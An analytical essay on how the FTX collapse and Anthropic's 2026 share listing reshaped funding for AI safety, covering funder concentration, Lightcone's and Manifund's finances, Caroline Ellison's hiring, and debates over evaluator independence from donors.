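Within days of the bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees who worked on AI, pandemics or building the EA community. Grantees could apply if they had lost promised money, or if they had been paid and wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors, though Open Philanthropy did not say how it would treat the second group. Habryka later asked Open Philanthropy and SFF for money to return to the creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and SFF gave Lightcone a general grant that barely covered its existing bills.

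Open Philanthropy also paused most new commitments to "longtermist" work, which aims to benefit the long-term future and includes AI safety. It then raised its standard for grants. A funder with a fixed budget can rank possible grants by the good it expects per dollar and fund them in order until the money runs out. When a second large funder disappears, its best grantees apply to the remaining one and displace grants near the bottom of the list. Open Philanthropy estimated that about 45% of its recent longtermist grants would not have met the new standard. This does not mean that it cut its spending by 45%.

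Along with FTX's collapse, a fall in Facebook's share price reduced the funding available to EA causes. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Facebook shares, which lost almost two-thirds of their value during 2022. Benjamin Todd estimated that the total capital available to EA causes had fallen to about a third of its earlier level, and that an extra dollar did roughly twice as much good as it had the previous summer. His estimates implied that donors who could still give had become more important, and that many projects that had seemed worth funding in early 2022 no longer were.

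The higher bar for funding was probably healthy in part. The Future Fund had wanted to test how fast it could give money away, and its staff thought the open call had gone somewhat worse than they expected. But a sudden change of standard hurts people who planned around the old one. Jack Lewars worried in *What might FTX mean for effective giving and EA funding*, posted four days after the bankruptcy, that some grantees had bought buildings with high running costs without considering what would happen if the money stopped.

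Lightcone planned a conference center in Berkeley, called Lighthaven, while the Future Fund was encouraging it to expand aggressively. FTX never paid for the center directly. Lightcone bought the site, a former hotel, for $16.5 million, spent about $6 million more on renovation, and was left with interest payments of $1 million a year. It had expected an annual loss of about $1 million, which donors would have to cover. Demand was much higher than it had planned for, and by 2025 the center earned $3.2 million against expenses of $3.6 million. The plan more or less worked, but Lightcone had to find other support in the meantime.

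### What the smaller funders could replace

The Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, was the obvious alternative for individuals. One of its specialties was paying people to learn the skills they needed for AI safety research, and many of the Future Fund's regranters had supported similar people. But the Long-Term Future Fund itself depended on donations, and the settlement with the estate covered about $750,000 that FTX had given it.

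SFF was better placed to help organizations. Each round, it asks a changing group of recommenders to assess applicants, then uses software to combine their judgments and divide the money. Lightcone helped build this system. Habryka wrote in late 2024 that SFF and two other grantmaking programs had used it to distribute more than $100 million over five years.

He also said that SFF applies its conflict-of-interest rules strictly. About half the recommenders usually had to stay out of decisions about Lightcone because they were friends with its staff, which reduced its funding. Lightcone could not apply to the Long-Term Future Fund at all because he worked for it. These examples are better evidence than a written policy that people take such rules seriously, since the rules cost a well-connected applicant money. They also show how small the field was, if a fund that wanted independent judges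 could find so few who did not know the applicant.

Lightcone is an example of how little of the lost money smaller funders could replace. Its three main sources had been the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and SFF. After FTX failed, Lightcone cut its spending from $8 million a year to $3 million. It then lost Open Philanthropy's funding too. According to Habryka, Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give most of their money, would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone or almost any project that involved building the "rationality" community around LessWrong. He attributed this to concern about Moskovitz's reputation, and said most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding.

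Individuals filled part of the gap. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave $1 million each in 2023, and many people gave smaller amounts. Lightcone had more varied support than before, though not by choice, and was operating on less than half its old budget.

### From two dominant donors to one

In November 2022, Lewars (2022) estimated that about 85% of the money EA expected had come from two sources, which depended on the value of two or three volatile assets. Forecasts had rarely accounted for one or both sources quickly losing value. He wanted the movement to look for more donors, from billionaires to people who gave part of their salary.

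When one of two dominant donors disappears, funding becomes more concentrated even if the other gives no more than before. If the two had supplied 50% and 35% of the money, and everyone else 15%, losing the second donor would raise the first's share to 50 out of 65, or about 77%. For that share to fall back to half, the other donors together would have to give more than three times as much as before.

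The actual shares for AI safety are harder to estimate, because there is no official yearly total and any figure depends on whether it includes safety teams inside AI companies, government institutes and university research on related subjects. But charitable funding for the organizations in this story seems to have depended on a few large donors. EV's British arm still relied on Open Philanthropy for most of its income in 2025, and Lightcone had to rebuild its budget after Open Philanthropy withdrew. SFF was a real alternative, but most of its money came from one man.

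Lewars also thought more donors would reduce the influence of a few decision-makers. The Future Fund had achieved something like this with a single donor, since its regranting program let more than 100 people act on their own judgment, but they all lost their budgets when Bankman-Fried's money vanished. By contrast, when Good Ventures made its decision about Lightcone, the donor still had plenty of money and the grantmakers still liked the project, but he could overrule them. Depending on one honest donor would protect the field from another FTX, but it could still lose funding if that donor's priorities changed.

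It is hard to estimate how much money AI safety would have had without the FTX collapse, because OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy and public interest in AI then grew very quickly. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a new team, now the AI Security Institute, to study the risks of advanced AI. Growth in total spending after 2022 is poor evidence that the field had recovered from the collapse, since ChatGPT would probably have attracted new money even if FTX had survived.

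LessWrong's traffic is a small example of the two effects working against each other. By many measures, activity on the site jumped in 2023, fell in 2024 and reached a new high in 2025. Habryka attributed the 2023 spike largely to ChatGPT and Eliezer Yudkowsky's widely read warnings about AI. He thought the FTX collapse had reduced activity at almost everything connected to EA, probably including LessWrong, but had affected LessWrong less than 80,000 Hours or the EA Forum. He saw a similar pattern in funding, where by late 2024 a great many philanthropists wanted to help reduce the risks of AI, but trust was unusually low and there were few good ways to direct their donations.

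FTX's collapse directly left grantees without money they had counted on, forced several organizations to repay what they had spent, and made the remaining large funder more selective. ChatGPT's release drew in governments and new donors, but no private funder on Open Philanthropy's scale replaced FTX. By the end of 2025, AI safety philanthropy had mostly gone from two dominant donors to one, with a wider range of smaller donors. Donors who became rich through Anthropic could change this, but if most of their wealth is in Anthropic shares, a fall in the share price could shrink many of their gifts at the same time.

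## Money from Anthropic as a test of the lessons

On 19 November 2026, four years after FTX failed, the AI company Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq. Its founders and staff became very rich, at least on paper, and many of them had already promised to give much of that wealth away. If a large part of it goes to AI safety, the field will have far bigger donors than Bankman-Fried was, and they will own shares in one of the companies whose conduct the field is supposed to judge.

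### The shares and the promises

The listing valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The company has pledged 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in January that other staff had individually promised shares worth billions (Stock, 2026, *Effective Altruism’s big payday*).

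Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made about $840 million in grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million of that went to "long-term and existential risk", mostly AI safety, by the count in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). Anthropic's 5% alone is worth almost 90 times Coefficient's yearly total.

Nobody appears to have published a figure for how much Anthropic money has reached AI safety groups. Insiders usually can't sell their shares until some months after a listing, so most of the money has probably not moved yet. In September, Stan (2026) wrote in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that another $40 billion a year of giving depended on two stock market listings. That figure is a forecast, and it is startlingly large for a field in which a $36 million grant supports Redwood Research, a well-known AI safety nonprofit.

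Some pledges will never lead to donations. Stock retells the story of a former employee who was asked in his job interview whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He could not tell whether the offer depended on his answer. He said yes, then resigned before receiving any shares.

A promise to give to charity also doesn't commit the donor to giving to EA. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026), a fierce critic of the movement, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects the listing to send the movement billions. Amodei was an early figure in EA but now denies any link, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). How he and the other founders divide their money among causes matters more to grantees than whether he identifies with EA.

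### FTX's own stake in Anthropic

Bankman-Fried was one of Anthropic's largest early backers. His companies invested $500 million in Anthropic before the collapse, and the FTX estate still held just under 8% of the company in early 2024. The estate sold about two-thirds of the stake that March for $884 million and the rest a few months later for about $452 million. The total of roughly $1.3 billion was more than two and a half times what FTX had paid, and it went toward repaying creditors.

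The estate would have made far more by waiting to sell its Anthropic shares. Even if later funding rounds had cut its stake to 4%, the shares would have been worth about $60 billion at the listing, more than five times the losses Judge Kaplan counted at sentencing. But the estate had to repay people who had been waiting for their money, and nobody in 2024 could have counted on such a rise.

In 2022, the largest new donor to AI safety was therefore also a major shareholder in an AI company. The leaders' later reflections are mostly about the fraud and do not mention anyone at the Future Fund or its grantees objecting to this at the time.

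### Where the comparison with FTX fails and where it holds

Anthropic differs from FTX in several ways that matter to a charity. Nobody alleges that Anthropic has taken its customers' money. Outside investors now set the price of its shares every trading day and can read its accounts, whereas much of Alameda's apparent wealth was in a token that FTX had issued. Anthropic's seven founders and many of its employees also decide separately what to give, so one person's disgrace or change of mind would not cancel everyone's grants.

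Recipients are therefore less likely to have to pay back a gift. If a donor was solvent and honest when they gave, a later fall in the share price does not by itself allow anyone to reclaim the donation. If an employee did go bankrupt later, the 1998 law that gave little protection to FTX's grantees might protect the recipients, because it covers gifts from individuals.

As with FTX, a large part of the field's expected money depends on the fortunes of one company. In one respect the position is more awkward than in 2022, because Anthropic builds the systems that AI safety groups test, criticize and propose laws about, so its shareholders' money can influence that work. FTX ran a cryptocurrency exchange, which AI researchers had no professional reason to hold an opinion about.

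### Spending promises, and depending on one industry

Charities that had signed leases or hired staff because FTX had promised them money learned to spend only what they had received. It is too early to say whether they still follow that rule. KQED's headline describes nonprofits as "preparing to scale", which could mean anything from drafting a plan to taking on a building. No public survey covers how AI safety groups are budgeting for the new money.

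One grantmaker, Manifund, has published some figures on its finances. It is a small charity whose website matches donors with projects, many of them in AI safety. Its founder, Austin Chen, wrote in the autumn that it held $6–8 million, most of it already assigned to donors' accounts or particular projects. Manifund's own unrestricted money came to about $400,000, enough for three to six months. It can therefore make many grants from money it already holds, but its own reserves are small.

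Chen has also asked how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years, which is the right question about the concentration of funding. It comes first in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), a list of problems he wrote for an AI safety strategy summit in October and published after collecting comments from about five informed people. One commenter reported that Claude put the chance of such a loss at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher.

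He then asked how exposed AI safety funding would be. He suspected that, besides AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation, the field's older donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also have a lot of money in AI. Both men were early investors in Anthropic. So an organization that replaced some of its Coefficient money with gifts from Anthropic staff and a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund would have three funders, but much less protection than three independent funders would provide.

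Suppose a group gets 70% of its income from people whose wealth is in AI shares, and those shares fall by 80%. If the donors cut their gifts in proportion, the group loses 56% of its income, whether it has two such donors or fifty. Fifty donors who hold the same shares all become poorer whenever the price falls, which would almost never happen to fifty donors with unrelated fortunes. Donors can reduce the problem by selling shares early and holding the proceeds in something else.

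One of Chen's commenters suggested that this might not matter, because money for AI safety would be worth much less after a crash. If AI progress stalled, the dangers would become less urgent as the funding dried up, whereas the crypto crash of 2022 cut funding without making them less urgent. But Chen pointed out that the crash might have a different cause, such as the government shutting Anthropic down in favor of a rival. AI development would then continue while many of the people studying its risks lost their income.

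There is little sign that fundraisers are courting other kinds of donor as energetically as they are pursuing Anthropic money. Writing about San Francisco, Chen complained that people who earn ordinary salaries and give part of them away "seem almost forgotten in the mad rush" to train AI safety workers or win Anthropic money. This is one person's impression of one city, though Anthropic has its headquarters there. It also suggests that fundraisers have put the prospect of Anthropic money ahead of the call after FTX for a wider range of donors, from billionaires down.

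### Who examines the donors

MacAskill advised looking at the incentives and oversight a donor works under, and said he had AI companies in mind. Charities can now easily do part of this for Anthropic by reading its prospectus. More than 90 pages of it warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Scharpf (2026) in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*.

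A prospectus is for investors, though, and mainly covers what could reduce the value of their shares. An AI safety group also needs to know whether the company keeps its safety promises when they cost it money, and who could overrule its executives if it broke them. No grantee appears to have published a review of this kind as a condition of accepting gifts from Anthropic's shareholders.

Nathan Young, who had earlier argued that more openness about FTX was worth some legal risk, thinks failing to examine donors was one of the main mistakes of 2022. In his view, Open Philanthropy should have set aside money to investigate both Bankman-Fried and its own donors, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, however awkward that would have been. He asked how the movement could now pay for "semi adversarial" work on its largest funders, and whether anyone would listen if the findings were unwelcome.

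That proposal goes further than EV's donor checks, because it would have people investigate a funder they already like and depend on. It would also be hard to carry out, because an investigator paid by the funder would have a conflict of interest, and one paid by somebody else would need a donor willing to annoy the most prominent people in the field.

### Fast regranting returns

Young made this suggestion under a question he posted on LessWrong on 23 November 2026, four days after the listing, titled *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (Young, 2026). He wrote that the field might be back in a period of "freewheeling regranting" like 2022. Setting the fraud aside, he asked which mistakes grantmakers and the wider community had made, which grants had done the most harm, and what the funding program Lightcone Commons could do to make things go better this time.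 He also invited investigative journalists to apply to the program. His post does not give its budget or rules.

Some regranting continued after FTX collapsed. In 2023 Manifund started a program to give away about $2 million over six months on the recommendations of individual regrantors, and credited the Future Fund with pioneering the model. In its announcement, Manifund noted that MacAskill had cited regranting as a way to diversify EA's funding. In 2022, however, regranting had diversified only who made the grant decisions, not where the money came from.

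On the day Young posted, only Chen and Young himself replied, and neither named a harmful grant. Chen thought the major errors of 2022 were mostly things people had failed to do. If so, a list of bad grants would miss most of the harm, which would have come from failing to fund projects or ask questions.

The two men did discuss in detail whether to keep regrantors' names private. The Future Fund kept the names private so that people would not change their behavior around regrantors. Chen respected the reasoning but suspected that the secrecy had not really worked, and Manifund names its regrantors publicly. Young had heard that some groups of friends tried to impress regrantors anyway, and had heard at least one story of a regrantor who favored people they found attractive. These reports are secondhand and anonymous, so they are more useful for identifying risks than for estimating how often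 these things happened.

Publishing the regrantors' names lets ambitious applicants know whom to flatter. Keeping the names private may not prevent this, since those applicants may learn them from friends, and it stops everyone else from noticing that a grant went to a regrantor's housemate. Young suggested stricter reporting of conflicts of interest, along with prediction markets on whether each of the program's evaluators would fail to declare something that people later decided was an important conflict. These markets could give outsiders a reason to look for undeclared ties, though they might also encourage gossip about people who have done nothing wrong.

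He also wanted some way to report bad behavior across AI safety as a whole, but did not know how to build one without scaring people. He thought CEA's community health team had done better than a typical replacement would have, but acknowledged that others strongly disagree. Chen's idea was an "AI safety court" that would hear allegations and publish its verdicts and reasons, at far less expense than a real court. He noted that the CEA team does not try to play this role and focuses more on EA.

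A private court would face the same reluctant witnesses and legal risks as an inquiry into FTX. Four years after the collapse, two people who know the field well were still proposing that somebody create a channel for warnings.

### Manifund hires Caroline Ellison

According to a photo caption in Jacobin's article, Manifund had recently hired Caroline Ellison for its administrative staff "against considerable uproar". Ellison ran Alameda when it was spending FTX customers' money. She pleaded guilty, testified against Bankman-Fried and received a two-year prison sentence.

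Manifund had announced the appointment on 11 September 2026 in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026). "Carol" was Ellison, who had published work and helped Manifund's users under that name for two months. She had begun a trial on 13 July and a full-time job on 10 August. She would develop the charity's funding platform and research how to direct donations well, and she also expected to work on operations, customer support and the newsletter.

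Chen gave personal and practical reasons. He liked her writing and had invited her to a festival he runs, where she asked about joining his team. He felt indebted to the Future Fund, which had provided seed funding for his earlier company, Manifold, and had paid for the retreat that drew him into EA. He believed in redemption, and pointed out that she had admitted her faults, worked to repay creditors and served her time. She was also useful, having built a tool that found several transactions in the five to six figures that were wrongly recorded in Manifund's database.

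Ellison wrote that she was deeply sorry for what she had done and understood why people might not want to work with her. She had not wanted a public announcement during the trial period in case Manifund let her go a month later.

Most of the reaction concerned Manifund's judgment. Cate Hall, commenting under the announcement, called the decision "truly terrible" and expected it to damage other EA organizations. Another commenter, Electrace, thought only one of Chen's reasons should matter to an employer, the hire's competence, and that building such a tool was the least one could expect of anyone in the job. Electrace also asked whether Manifund had advertised the post or considered anyone else.

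The most consequential reply came from Zach Robinson, the head of CEA, who wrote that Ellison "hasn't done the work" to earn back the community's trust and that Manifund had not shown it would be a responsible steward of that community, as Toon (2026) reported in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*. CEA would not give Manifund a platform, such as a recruiting booth at its events, for the foreseeable future. Chen had written on X that the controversy might be "lights out" for Manifund.

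He did not contest CEA's decision, which he called entirely reasonable, and he apologized for making its work harder. His main defense was that Manifund was small, so he had not expected anyone to take its hiring as a statement by the whole movement. It had two full-time staff, and by his rough estimate it had moved about $10 million in a year when EA moved between $1 billion and $10 billion.

The pseudonym is harder to defend than the appointment. Chen apologized for a "minor deception" but still thought it had been right, because famous people often work under another name. He invited skeptics to inspect Manifund's finances and source code, including Ellison's individual changes. Few charities offer this much access, and it is a better safeguard than his opinion of her character. But for two months, the donors and applicants who dealt with "Carol" didn't know they had a reason to inspect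 anything. Good controls might make it safe for a person convicted of financial fraud to work on a donation platform, but users should have been able to decide whether to rely on those controls.

The FTX estate is also trying to recover FTX money from Manifund. It sued Manifold for $508,000 in 2024, added Manifund to the case in July 2025 and now seeks at least $1,508,000, according to Piancey (2026) in *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*. Piancey thought it looked bad for a charity to withhold money from FTX's creditors, and worse to then hire a former head of Alameda.

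Chen replied to similar criticism on the forum. The Future Fund had given $500,000 for a program in which successful traders on Manifold, a prediction market, chose charities to receive donations. Over about two years, most of the money went to charities, including about $61,000 to GiveWell, $38,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund and $27,000 to Rethink Priorities. Manifund had offered to return what was left, but the case continued. Chen was considering a large personal donation to help settle it.

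One forum member seemed to think that Manifund should return the full $500,000 even if the estate accepted less. Chen found this unintuitive and asked for an explanation. A settlement ends the legal debt, but whether Manifund would still have a moral duty to repay the rest is less clear, because any discount reduces what creditors receive, and some recipients of small FTX grants held themselves to the stricter standard. Chen also worried that many people would refuse to work with Manifund even if it repaid everything, which would remove one practical reason to repay in full.

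CEA's response is some evidence that practice has changed. After the complaints of 2018, no one wrote down a judgment that later colleagues could consult. In 2026 the head of CEA publicly explained its decision about another organization within two weeks. But this was an easy case, because a court had already convicted Ellison and CEA had little money at stake in its relationship with Manifund. It would be much harder to give a similar warning about a major donor whom nobody has charged with anything.

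### Can the field judge a company whose shareholders pay for it?

Several critics argued around the time of the listing that the movement is again too close to its donors. The most specific criticism is *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations that study or test AI. The forum wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, much as resident inspectors work at nuclear plants, and says they should be "meaningfully independent".

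Bak-Coleman traced the members' money and staff. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, those charities start or support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities, and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI, then at an EA-funded research center and the EA grantmaker Longview, and now runs an evaluator called Guidelight.

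Bak-Coleman takes his standard from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Under METR's policy, staff are to write out any conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider reading it would have materially less trust in the assessment. For comparison, he asks readers to imagine donors with investments in oil companies funding environmental inspectors. He expects people to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, or that former AI company employees have sold theirs. He answers that the problem is structural, whatever any individual has done, and that the public has to be able to believe that evaluators are independent.

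His map establishes the links but does not identify an assessment that they distorted. The replies he anticipates are also stronger than he allows. Someone who has sold their shares no longer gains when the company does well, and a charity that holds shares cannot spend them on the donor's personal benefit. Still, moving shares into a charitable fund removes only the donor's private interest in Anthropic's success. The field keeps its interest, because the fund's grantees can hope for more money when Anthropic prospers.

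Personal ties complicate matters further. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Joe Carlsmith, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, joined later that year to help shape the character of its Claude models. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) sets out his views on safety-minded people working at AI companies and discloses that he showed the post to both organizations' communications staff. The FTX collapse showed the need for this kind of openness. It lets readers discount what he says, but it does not help a former colleague decide whether to fund a harsh report on Anthropic.

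Jacobin makes the broader argument that AI safety fails EA's own tests for a good cause. It says the problem is no longer neglected, since Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion, and that nobody has a reliable technical plan for solving it. It adds that much safety research has made AI more capable. In this view, the money serves to support a self-selecting community of researchers through fellowships, conferences and think tanks.

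The first of these points confuses a company's valuation with its budget for safety research. The valuation is what investors will pay for a share of the company's future profits, and very little of it is a budget for such research. The lack of a plan could equally be a reason to fund more research. Jacobin is more persuasive about who receives the money. When donors, grantmakers and grantees are friends, and often former colleagues, the people giving the money will find it hard to tell whether a project is good or just familiar.

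Scharpf, a development economist, directly compares the listing with FTX and calls EA "virtue-washing for reckless wealth making". She credits Anthropic with refusing Pentagon demands to drop limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, a decision that hurt the company. Stock complains that utilitarians can often persuade themselves that whatever benefits them also benefits everyone. Evan Hubinger proposes a firm rule as a remedy for this weakness, and it would apply equally to a grantee who starts to find reasons to go easy on a donor.

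Criticism of Anthropic from within AI safety is easy to find. On the day of the listing, the magazine AI Frontiers published *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026). It also ran a warning by Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction. In September, *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the center's newsletter, led with the news that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic over the danger of extinction.

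People in the field are therefore still willing to attack the company. But critics who neither have nor want its shareholders' money risk no funding by speaking, and silence among those who do want it would be almost impossible to detect, because outsiders rarely learn of reports that were never written. A clearer test would be an organization that accepts a large gift from Anthropic's founders or staff, publishes findings that hurt the company, and then has its funding renewed. No such case appears to be public yet.
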